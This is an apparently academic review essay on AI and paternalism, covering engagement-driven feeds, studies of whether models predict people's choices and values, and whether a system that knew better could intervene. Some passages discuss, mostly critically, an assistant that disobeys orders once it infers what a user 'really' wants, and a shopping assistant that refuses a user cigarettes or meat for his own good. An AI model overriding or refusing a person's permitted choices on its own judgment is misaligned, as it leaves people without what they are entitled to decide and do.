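- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
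- s, the "span", is the chance after each video that the reflective self is still interested.
- m, the "moreishness", is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self.

On average, the user watches 1/(1 − s) videos that the reflective self wants, followed by m/(1 − m) that it doesn't. The average benefit of a visit is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − s) − mW/(1 − m)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, so each wanted video is worth 2 more than Nora's alternative and each unwanted one costs her 1. The company tries two ways of improving the feed:

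| Feed | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (s = 0.8, m = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More interesting (s = 8/9, m = 0.5) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| More moreish (s = 0.8, m = 5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The company sees only the totals. Both changes raise the average visit from 6 videos to 10, but one nearly doubles the benefit to Nora and the other nearly halves it. If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, her visits will grow to 15 videos and no longer benefit her. Any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

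Visits can also get longer for a reason unrelated to impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a ten-video series when one short video would have been enough.

The model fits long visits better than frequent ones. In it, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so Nora's 20 visits a day would count as 20 sensible decisions. If she often finds the feed open before she notices reaching for her phone, an observer needs a different model. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, much as the planner of the cigarette tax trusted the smoker's calm view. That assumption is plausible for crisps, but some people think their reflective selves are too strict.

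### What people click on and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter (now X) showed people with what they said they wanted to see. Twitter ranked posts by predicting how users would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it.

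Overall, users liked Twitter's selection very slightly better than the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary.) But they liked the political posts in Twitter's selection less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's selection contained angrier posts and more hostility between political camps, and made users feel worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks posts by engagement. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a bad guide to which political posts they wanted.

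The researchers then ranked about twenty posts for each user by that user's own answers and kept the top ten. This hypothetical feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Most of the reduction came from dropping posts by the user's political opponents and posts that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers caution that they had very few posts to choose from, and that Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat what people say they want as the same thing as what is good for them, since they may ask for a feed that spares them all criticism.

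### A robot that knows what you meant

If a system could infer what people want, it might serve them better by sometimes ignoring what they tell it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot obeys every order, while the other uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and then does whatever serves those wants best. If its model of the person is correct, the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one. If the person makes mistakes, it does better, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

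The advantage comes from combining many orders. Suppose Nora tells an assistant every evening when to switch off the feed. She usually says eleven, which suits her, but occasionally says two in the morning and is exhausted the next day. After a hundred evenings, the assistant can recognise two o'clock as a mistake.

But perhaps Nora's sister, who lives abroad, broadcasts live once a month at one in the morning. If the assistant's model includes only sleep and entertainment, it will treat the order to stay on until two as another slip, and Nora will miss the broadcast. In the simulations, robots whose models left out things the person cared about sometimes did worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models included too many possible concerns still did better than obedient ones. Milli and colleagues also describe a partial safeguard. A certain kind of robot should nearly always agree with the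 first order it receives if its model is correct. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying.

The robot's advantage also depends on the mistakes being random. If Nora asks for another hour every night because she can't stop, all hundred orders will be the same, and the assistant will conclude that she wants another hour. Compulsion and bias produce repeated mistakes like this, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that they mislead observers who expect only random error.

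### What an observer would have to add

The obvious remedy is to ask Nora. She might say she would like to open the feed three times a day, which her record of 20 visits could not show. An observer who believes her has decided that what she says when calm counts for more than what she does on the sofa at midnight. That is usually reasonable, but it is a judgment about which of her attitudes matter. Her statements may also conflict, as Mr R.'s did before and after his accident.

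Some recent systems try to find people's reasons without asking them directly. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that observes someone's computer use for several days and infers the motives behind it. In the paper's example, a student has a chatbot do her homework, and the system infers that she wants to learn the subject but has taken on too much. It can do this partly because the records include things she wrote, and presumably also because the language model that interprets them has absorbed assumptions about students from human writing. This may well be how a machine could acquire the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people rely on. Zhao and colleagues checked the system's inferences by asking the users.

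An observer could also wait and see what Nora regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies ask users how much of their time on the platform was unwanted. They warn against aiming only to minimise that time, since people who never visit have nothing to regret and may be missing something good. Relying on regret also gives authority over the earlier self to the later one, who knows how things turned out but may have forgotten how much fun the evening was.

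Measures of well-being don't rely on anyone's verdict about the choice itself. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. If Nora gave up the feed for a month and felt better, that would be evidence against the feed. But the observer has to decide which feelings to count. Readers of posts selected by Twitter felt angrier, but also a little happier, than readers of the latest posts. People also want things other than feeling good. Someone may follow the news of a war every day, feel wretched, and think that looking away would be worse.

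Finally, an observer can make assumptions about how people go wrong. Suppose a man pays extra to bet on tails whenever a fair coin has landed heads three times. We conclude that he misunderstands chance, because we assume that nobody wants tails for its own sake. Köszegi and Rabin think that such assumptions let us infer both people's preferences and their mistakes from their choices. But these assumptions are judgments of value, and while hardly anyone would dispute the one about tails, many people would dispute that nobody really wants to watch videos 20 times a day.

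*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* examines a popular way of making such assumptions, which Hausman calls "preference purification". Economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without the faulty reasoning. The paper criticises this approach. One worry is that there may be nothing to reconstruct. If Nora sets limits in the morning and breaks them at night, she may have different views of the feed at those times and no settled view underlying them.

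Sometimes every kind of evidence agrees. Suppose Nora says that she watches the feed too much, regrets it most evenings, feels better in weeks without it, and has deleted the app twice. An observer would then need only modest assumptions to conclude that the feed is bad for her. Suppose instead that she calls it a waste of time, but is happier on days when she watches it and never regrets it. More records could show exactly how much happier she is on those days, but not whether her mood or her opinion is the better guide to what is good for her.

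## How well do trained systems predict what people choose and value?

A record of Nora's 20 daily visits to her video feed may not show whether the feed is good for her, but it makes it a safe bet that she will open it again tonight. Researchers have tried to predict much more than that, including people's personalities, their answers to surveys, and the treatment they would want if they were unconscious. Some of the results make it sound as if machines already know people better than people know themselves. Whether a result supports the epistemic superiority premise depends on four questions:

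- Did the system receive records of behaviour, or what people said about themselves? A system that needs a two-hour interview can't learn about someone who never agreed to one.
- Did it predict a choice, a trait, a value the person holds on reflection, or how well the person's life would go later?
- Did anyone compare its prediction with the person's own? A system can beat a coin toss, or a spouse, without knowing better than the person.
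- Did its accuracy hold for unusual people and in new situations? Rules made for the average person already work tolerably well for everyone else.

### Personality from Facebook likes

The best-known early result comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The researchers trained a model to predict 86,220 volunteers' scores on a 100-question personality questionnaire from the Facebook pages each had liked. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings of themselves, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a friend. The model needed about 10 likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

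The researchers scored these predictions against the volunteers' ratings of themselves, so the model could beat friends and relatives but not the volunteers. Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether a model can know better than the person. It compared how well the model's personality scores and the volunteers' own scores predicted outcomes such as drug use, physical health and political attitudes, and the model's scores did better for some outcomes. But a score based on likes may contain more than personality, because liking a brand of vodka may show that someone drinks as well as how outgoing they are. The researchers also didn't ask the volunteers to predict their own drug use, which they could presumably have done well.

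### The next choice in an experiment

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, used choices instead of likes. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset of 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. In many of these experiments, people choose repeatedly between options and learn which pays better. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The resulting model gave the choices these participants made a geometric average probability of about 64 per cent, against about 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists use for particular tasks.

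Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some experiments that differed from its training. It was trained on a task with a story about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted choices well when another study used magic carpets in the story instead. It also did so in an experiment with three options, although its training had included only the two-option version.

In these tests, though, Centaur predicted each choice after seeing the same person's earlier ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had it continue from its own choices instead. In a task where the better option changes halfway through, Centaur never switched in some runs. In another, it kept using outdated rules and stopped following correct ones more often than people do. The evidence is mixed, since Binz and colleagues had found human-like behaviour when they ran Centaur this way in three tasks.

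Predicting a person's next choice is different from predicting their choices over a longer period, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to intervene. Someone following a car can often guess its next turn from the last few without knowing where the driver is going. But a friend deciding whether to hide a smoker's cigarettes needs to forecast the next month without seeing each day's choices first.

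*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people arrive at their choices. This objection matters only if an intervener needs to know why someone acts, as well as what they will do next. For example, Nora could make the same visits to the feed out of enjoyment or compulsion, so predicting them correctly wouldn't show which was the reason.

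### Simulations of particular people

Centaur had only data on what its participants had done in the experiment. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money. In the current version of the study, the researchers gave each person's material, minus the answers to be predicted, to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person would.

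On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

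When the researchers deleted 80 per cent of the interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. A smaller model trained on interviews, surveys and other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 per cent.

Other writers still quote a figure of 85 per cent from an earlier version of this study. That figure was the simulations' accuracy divided by the consistency of people's own answers. The same calculation now gives about 92 per cent, although the simulations get more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

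The last row of the table is the closest the study comes to a person's own forecast. Someone who answers a question today is, in effect, predicting what they will say in a fortnight, and so far people do this better than the simulations. But a system could in principle do better than 79.5 per cent. Suppose a man is unsure about the death penalty and says he supports it 80 per cent of the time when asked. If his answers on different days are independent, any two of them will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A system that detected which way he leans and always predicted support would be right 80 per cent of the time, so it would predict his next answer better than his last answer did. To find out whether it could also predict his answers better than he can, someone would have to ask him which way he leans.

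The simulations did much worse with behaviour. In five games with real money at stake, such as deciding how much to share with another player, the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most detailed simulations were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everybody would have been off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulations leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when they have something to gain.

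A harder test used "digital twins", which are language models built from a person's answers to respond as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, had collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and put the same questions to their twins. They compared the people's answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes.

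The twins scored 74.8 per cent, where 100 means giving exactly the person's answer and 0 means missing by the whole length of the scale. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent, and a model with no information about the person scored 73.4. A model with only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6, so hundreds of further answers from the person made no measurable difference. A ministry that knew the smoker's age, income, education and similar facts would have predicted the answers just as closely.

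The extra answers did help to rank people. The average correlation between people's responses and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic model. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might give them both a 3, and their twins might give them 3 and 5. Every guess is off by one point, but only the twins' ratings show which person feels less in control. That might be useful for deciding whom to help first, but not whether either person needs help.

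The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or politics further from the centre. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a famous experiment, the twins, like people, tended to stick with whichever option was already selected for them. They did not show this tendency in a newly designed experiment that tested for it, a difference probably due to the model's training data describing the famous one.

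The twins tended to answer factual questions with perfect knowledge, which their human counterparts lacked. This is a problem for a paternalist who relies on them, because a paternalist mainly wants to foresee people's mistakes. A twin that weighs the odds might predict that a smoker will keep tonight's resolution, when anyone who had watched the last four fail would expect this one to fail too.

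Park and colleagues report better results on some of these points. Their richest simulations resembled the actual person more than a generic respondent, and differences in accuracy by education and income were no larger than the differences in people's own consistency. They used a newer model than GPT-4.1, which Peng and colleagues mainly relied on, but the newer models Peng and colleagues tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The questions probably also matter. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes, which people had also described in their interviews and other survey answers. When Park's simulations predicted what people would do with money, more information about them no longer helped.

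### Motives inferred from a screen

Park's simulations and the digital twins required people to describe themselves. The system that Zhao and colleagues built infers people's motives using only what appears on their screens, with their permission. It inferred, for example, that one participant acted decisively when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career.

Nine participants rated such statements from −3 to 3. The average was 1.30 for accuracy and 1.17 for whether a statement revealed something important about who they were. Plainer observations from an earlier system, such as which timer a participant used for work, averaged 1.72 for accuracy and −0.37 for revealing something important. In a separate test, twelve other people rated the help that an AI agent proposed based on its inferences. They gave it 4.60 out of 7 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84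 for an agent that knew only about the task. One of them thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the system's conclusions.

This is some of the best evidence that a record of people's behaviour can show them something about themselves that they hadn't put into words. The evidence is limited, though, because people readily accept vague descriptions of their own character, as readers of horoscopes do. The test also relies on users to judge accuracy, and they may deny an unwelcome truth, which the study then counts as inaccurate, or give a flattering falsehood a 3.

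Some of the errors were about what was good for people. The system flagged as a problem that one man spent time cooking with friends that he could have spent on research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not agree that this was a problem, though the statement made him briefly wonder whether he cooked too much. Another participant said that several statements were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break.

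### What an unconscious patient would want

Predictions of a person's wishes matter most directly when the person can't express them. Surrogates usually decide for incapacitated patients, and they correctly predict the patient's choice about two-thirds of the time. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. They suggested asking large numbers of people which treatments they would want in various medical situations, and recording characteristics such as their age, religion, education and experiences. Doctors could then estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from the answers of similar people.

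Critics objected that even an accurate prediction like this doesn't respect the patient, because it relies on what other people want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to train a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as the patient's own writings, so that its predictions would reflect that patient's values.

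Nobody has yet formally tested this version. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are still working on a prototype. They explain that testing is difficult because researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, and a patient who recovers may have changed in the meantime. The best available method is to describe medical situations to people who can still decide and compare their answers with the predictions.

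*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a test of this kind using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised proposal as too optimistic. The team built three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more about the individual's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

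So a statistical model can apparently do this task more accurately than a husband or wife, even using only demographic facts. But everyone was asked the same question, so how impressive 70.6 per cent is depends on how evenly their answers were divided. If two-thirds of them wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would have been right nearly as often.

Language models have reached similar accuracy in tests. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70 per cent accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the treatments differed in more obvious ways, so the close decisions, where a family most needs help, were harder to predict.

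Some of these patients were synthetic. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a test on 50 that the researchers generated from the choices of real people in a study of cancer care. According to *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, such tests involved patients with similar preferences, and it remains unclear whether models can make accurate predictions for people whose preferences differ. Patients with uncommon wishes have the most to gain from a personalised predictor, because a guess based on the average will get their wishes wrong.

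*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised predictor and proposes another use of AI. The predictor is unnecessary if a patient once wrote clearly that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, because her family can read that for themselves. It may be unhelpful if she wrote only about football, since it is far from clear what a model could learn from that about ventilators. The predictor would be most useful for patients who left many indirect clues but no clear statement.

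Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of earlier research in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Any predictor that relied on past statements would have failed for Mr R., the paralysed rider, because what he had told his wife was a poor guide to what he asked of his doctors after the accident.

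Even a perfect predictor of this sort wouldn't show that a machine knows better than the person. Doctors would use it because the patient can't answer, as an alternative to asking the patient's spouse. It is also meant to predict what the patient would have chosen, whether or not that choice would have been good for them.

### Testing whether a system knows better

The studies that tested systems on real people give these answers to the four questions:

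| Study | Input | What it predicted | Compared with | Unusual people and new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youyou and colleagues | Facebook likes | Traits, as people rated themselves | Friends and family; self-ratings for life outcomes | Less accurate for people with few likes |
| Binz and colleagues | Earlier choices in the experiment | The next choice | Specialised models | Good on altered tasks |
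| Park and colleagues | Interviews and surveys | Survey answers, traits and choices in games | People's own answers two weeks apart | Extra information no help in games |
| Peng and colleagues | Survey answers | Responses in new studies | Demographic models | Worse for several groups and on new tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Screen activity | Motives, as people judged them | An earlier system | Misled by an untypical week |
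| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Survey data | A stated wish about resuscitation | Partners | One medical question only |

Centaur and the digital twins are evidence only about what people will do or say. The Swiss predictor gives a reason to doubt spouses, but not patients. The Facebook study and the inferences from screen activity modestly support the premise, because both suggest that records can reveal things people leave out when they describe themselves. Park's results count slightly against the premise, at least for opinions, because people's own earlier answers were still the better predictor.

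*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that most of this research leaves out, between the choice a person makes, D, and the choice they would make after careful thought and with all the information then available, D*. The person's error is D − D*. Ordinary recommendation systems predict D, on the assumption that the errors average out to zero. Nudges are designed on the assumption that most people err in the same direction, for instance by saving too little. A system that knew better than the person would have to predict D* for that individual, including when it differs from D.

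Nobody can observe D* directly, but Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing for it by giving a small random sample of users more information and further suggestions. People who had already chosen as they would on reflection should be less likely to change their minds. The test is sensible, though a stubborn person would pass it without having reflected, and a suggestible person might abandon a good choice.

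A direct test of the premise would have people and systems make the same forecasts. Suppose 200 smokers have each resolved to quit tomorrow. Researchers ask them how likely they are to be smoking in six months, and how satisfied with their lives they would be if they were smoking then and if they weren't. A system makes the same forecasts from their records. Six months later, the researchers check whether the smokers' forecasts or the system's were closer. For satisfaction, they use the forecast that matches whether the person is smoking.

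If the system predicted relapses better than the smokers did, anyone relying on it would know better than the smokers whether they will carry out their own decisions. It might also predict their satisfaction better than they do, because people forecast their own feelings badly, as the students in the residence lottery did. But the test would measure each smoker's satisfaction only with the life they ended up living, so the researchers would still have to estimate how satisfied that person would have been otherwise. A smoker who prefers thirty years with cigarettes to forty without could keep smoking even after accepting all of the system's forecasts.

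## Would a system that knew better be entitled to intervene?

Suppose a system passes the test with the 200 smokers, forecasting their relapses and future life satisfaction better than they do. A company builds it into a shopping assistant. When a smoker asks for his usual packet of cigarettes, the assistant refuses and tells him he would regret them. If a friend had refused, he could have replied that it was his life, but it is less clear whom he should say this to when the refusal comes from a company's assistant.

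### Who is interfering?

Dworkin's, Shiffrin's and Quong's definitions of paternalism all require the intervener to hold some belief or opinion, so an assistant that has none can't be a paternalist on any of them. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but the smoker can object to paternalism without settling that question, because the people who set up the assistant may be paternalists even if the assistant isn't. Similarly, a landlord who fits a timer that turns off the heating at ten, so that his tenants will go to bed, is a paternalist even if the timer has no beliefs.

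Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, take the same view of coercion. In one example, an AI personal assistant won't let its user buy meat because that would break the rules its makers gave it. If anyone coerces the user, they argue, it is primarily the person or organisation that chose the rules, and the AI is only the means. The coercion is indirect, as it is when an abusive partner limits what the other can do with a bank account.

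Coercion is not always paternalistic. If the company forbids meat for the sake of animals, it imposes its morals on the customer, whereas forbidding it because of his cholesterol is paternalistic, even though the refusal may look exactly the same to him.

Steingrüber and Baum add that the refusal does not coerce a customer who can easily use another assistant or buy the meat himself. He is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if one assistant became the standard way to shop, its makers' rules would bind everyone. Because the smoker has a newsagent downstairs, he has suffered very little from the refusal. It may still be paternalistic, as hiding his packet was, even though he could have gone out for another.

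The comparison with a timer works less well for a trained model, because no employee decided that this man should go without cigarettes tonight. The company may have trained the model to look after its users, which led to the refusal. In that case it resembles a ministry that tells its officials to use their discretion, and it has a paternalistic policy without having thought about this smoker. But a model might start refusing cigarettes even if nobody trained it to care about health. Its makers would then have no paternalistic motive, and unless the model had one, definitions based on motive would imply that nobody had acted paternalistically. Cornell's definition fits this case better, because telling someone that he would regret his cigarettes expresses a claim to know better, whatever caused the refusal. If the company learns of the refusals and leaves them in place for the smokers' own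 good, Dworkin's definition also applies to the company, because that definition covers omissions.

### Choice engines

The best-known case for letting AI steer people extends the idea of nudges. Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2025) proposes "choice engines", which use some information about a person to recommend what to choose. For example, someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours gets a short list.

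Sunstein starts with the problems that arise when governments treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people who most need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same defect, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some households would pay to stop receiving them. So a policy can improve choices on average and still make people worse off overall. An engine could show a warning only to the people it helps. This would answer one part of Rizzo and Whitman's objection to planners, that a cigarette tax also falls on smokers with no bias to correct.

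Engines can be more or less paternalistic. One that only offers a menu may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic engine might show an "Are you sure?" prompt or require several extra clicks before an employee can choose a pension plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan. Sunstein wants engines to leave people a lot of freedom, because people care about different things.

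One of his examples is a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. If the savings arrive evenly, a buyer who rejects the car only because they come later must value a dollar next year at about 50 cents or less today. Hardly anyone would defend that on reflection, so the engine can recommend the car with very little information about the buyer. But the buyer may have another reason to reject it, such as a boot too small for his mother's wheelchair. He can ignore a recommendation in a few seconds, but if the engine has forbidden the other car, his mother has to stay at home.

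Sunstein also warns that engines may have their own biases, and that self-interested companies may use them to exploit people's mistakes, for example by enrolling workers in pension plans with high fees. He calls for legal safeguards against manipulation and deception.

*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) presents choice engines as a way to serve liberal goals, and draws on Mill's and Hayek's arguments that choosers know things outsiders don't. Those arguments are an awkward basis for a right to ignore the engine. If people should be free because they know best, each improvement in the engine weakens the case for letting them opt out. Sunstein also appeals to autonomy and dignity, but that argument for the opt-out doesn't depend on who knows more.

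### Believing a machine and obeying it

A recommendation can't help people who ignore it, so it matters how far they ought to rely on it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some systems, such as those that read medical scans, qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning that they are much better placed than their users to reach the truth in some field. On the view that Lange calls AI preemptionism, users should let such a system's output replace their own reasons for a belief rather than add to them. The same argument supports following the pharmacist's schedule of nicotine patches without reconsidering each dose.

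Lange thinks preemptionism is riskier with machines than with human experts. A user may assume that a system with an impressive record already accounts for everything the user knows. A system may also give no sign that a question is beyond its competence, whereas a human expert might hesitate or contradict themselves. And a doctor who adopts a machine's diagnosis without knowing its basis gives up their own reasons without getting any from the machine.

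Lange therefore recommends treating the output as one reason among others. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

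Otherwise they should defer, so the rule is rather close to the view it replaces. A preemptionist would worry about the fourth exception, since smokers are good at finding reasons why this time is different. When the smoker disagreed with the pharmacist, he was right on only six of the 42 days. If he decides he has special evidence against an equally reliable system on 12 such days, he can at best do as well as if he had always deferred, and only if the 12 include all six days on which he is right.

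All of this concerns what to believe. If the smoker defers completely and accepts that he will be less satisfied in six months if he keeps smoking, he has done everything a preemptionist asks of him, and he can still order the packet. He may care about something besides satisfaction, or he may knowingly choose the worse option. The system's record in forecasting satisfaction also doesn't make it an authority on how much satisfaction should count, a question that falls under Lange's first exception.

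If he refuses to believe the forecast, he may be reasoning badly, but that alone doesn't entitle anyone to prevent the consequences. A weather forecaster has no right to lock a man in his house to keep him from getting wet, even if the man is ignoring an excellent forecast. Unlike deferring, which a person does himself, overriding is something others do to him, and the objections about exclusion and standing apply to it however reliable the forecast is.

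Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, which fits this distinction. Under that definition, a system is an authority for someone only if the person correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help with their own goals in the field. Interveners mostly need authority over people who don't want their help, and they don't have it under this definition.

### Unstable lives

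The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that machines will know better than people about the things that matter most. In *Governmental and Technological Paternalism* (2023), he argues that algorithms can beat people at well-defined, stable tasks, such as chess, but not at ill-defined, unstable ones, such as finding the best mate or predicting human behaviour. He thinks it is misleading to treat algorithms as omniscient beings that should decide whom people marry or vote for.

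This is out of date as a general claim about prediction, because statistical models already predict people's wishes about resuscitation better than their partners do. The point about instability holds up better. A record of a man's twenties contains nothing about how he behaves later as a father, and the digital twins hardly beat demographic models on new tasks.

A defender of the machine could answer that the man has never been a father either. The machine only has to be less wrong than he is, and it may have the records of a million other new fathers. That seems a good reply about sleep and money. It is less convincing about whom to marry, because the success of a marriage depends partly on what the couple later decide to do. The machine's makers also can't easily check its advice about marriage, since nobody finds out how marrying someone else would have gone.

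### What people learn by choosing

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) raises a different worry, which would remain even if the advice were good. Koralus accepts that people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face in modern life, and that without it they may lose the ability to get things done. But the wrong kind of help may leave them with "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities come increasingly from the system rather than from themselves.

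The argument depends on what Koralus calls decentralised adaptive learning. Markets and science work because many people try things, see what happens and adjust, with nobody in charge of the result. A nudge relies on somebody's model of how the world works now. If that model guides most decisions, people get fewer chances to discover that it is wrong. For example, many employers promised a fixed pension for much of the twentieth century, and workers could sensibly accept it without thinking. When those schemes were replaced by ones that required planning, workers had little practice at it. Automatic enrolment in an index fund may suit most workers today, but it does nothing to prepare them for the next change.

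Koralus thinks personalisation is part of the problem, whereas Sunstein counts it as the great advantage of choice engines. People can complain together about a warning that everyone sees on a bottle, but if one person sees a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they may never find out that there is anything to discuss. Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that shows them gruesome pictures they dislike. Many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the assistant.

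Sunstein has long replied to critics of nudging that somebody has to set the default, so steering is unavoidable. Koralus answers that wording makes little difference to many choices, and that a default that arose by accident differs from one a planner designed. A better reply for Sunstein would be that people retire only once, so someone who is poor at eighty after choosing a bad pension can't use that lesson to choose a better one. The hours people save by accepting a default could go into decisions from which they do learn. Koralus could respond that other family members learn from such mistakes. A niece who watches her uncle run out of money may save more herself, but only if she knows that he made a choice.

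Koralus proposes assistants that question people as Socrates did, to help them examine their views without steering them towards an answer. This method is better suited to choosing a career than to choosing a dishwasher.

Brendan McCord makes a similar case against Sunstein in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. Besides his argument about self-knowledge, Mill said that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on every important decision for ten years can still opt out, but may no longer have the judgment to do it well. McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice assignments but 17 per cent worse in exams without it. Those students were supposed to be learning the material, whereas a woman buying a car usually just wants the car. People have also relied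 on good accountants for generations without this being seen as a threat to freedom. The worry is more serious if an engine advises her on everything, because she may then have no area left in which to practise her judgment.

McCord also objects that the engine has to define the ideal chooser whose decisions it imitates. If it classifies Nora's late-night videos as a failure of self-control, it will steer her away from them, and that steering may lead her to agree. The engine needs a standard that the data don't supply, just as it does when it infers her preferences from her record. Sunstein could let Nora set that standard herself, which would help, although the engine may already have influenced the judgment she uses to set it.

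Koralus's and McCord's objections can apply even when nobody interferes without consent. If Nora asks for the engine's advice and always takes it, nobody has treated her paternalistically, but she may still lose what Koralus and McCord want to protect.

### Can a machine look down on anyone?

An engine that tailors its help to each person's weaknesses has to measure them, which seems to conflict with Carter's opacity respect. So the targeting that makes an engine more accurate than a tax may also make it less respectful.

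Even if only people can owe each other respect, somebody decided to score the smoker's self-control and to act on the score. Opacity respect presumably restricts that decision, whether or not any employee looks at the number. Carter asks more of the state here than of individuals. A company is neither a state nor an individual, but one that runs the only practical way to shop has power over its customers more like a state's than a friend's.

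The objection is much weaker when the user asks for the measurement. If the smoker hands over five years of shopping records and asks when he is most likely to relapse, it is not disrespectful for the system to work it out. Sunstein's engines, as he defines them, start from information that people choose to provide. This defense does not apply to an engine that infers the same weakness from records collected for another purpose.

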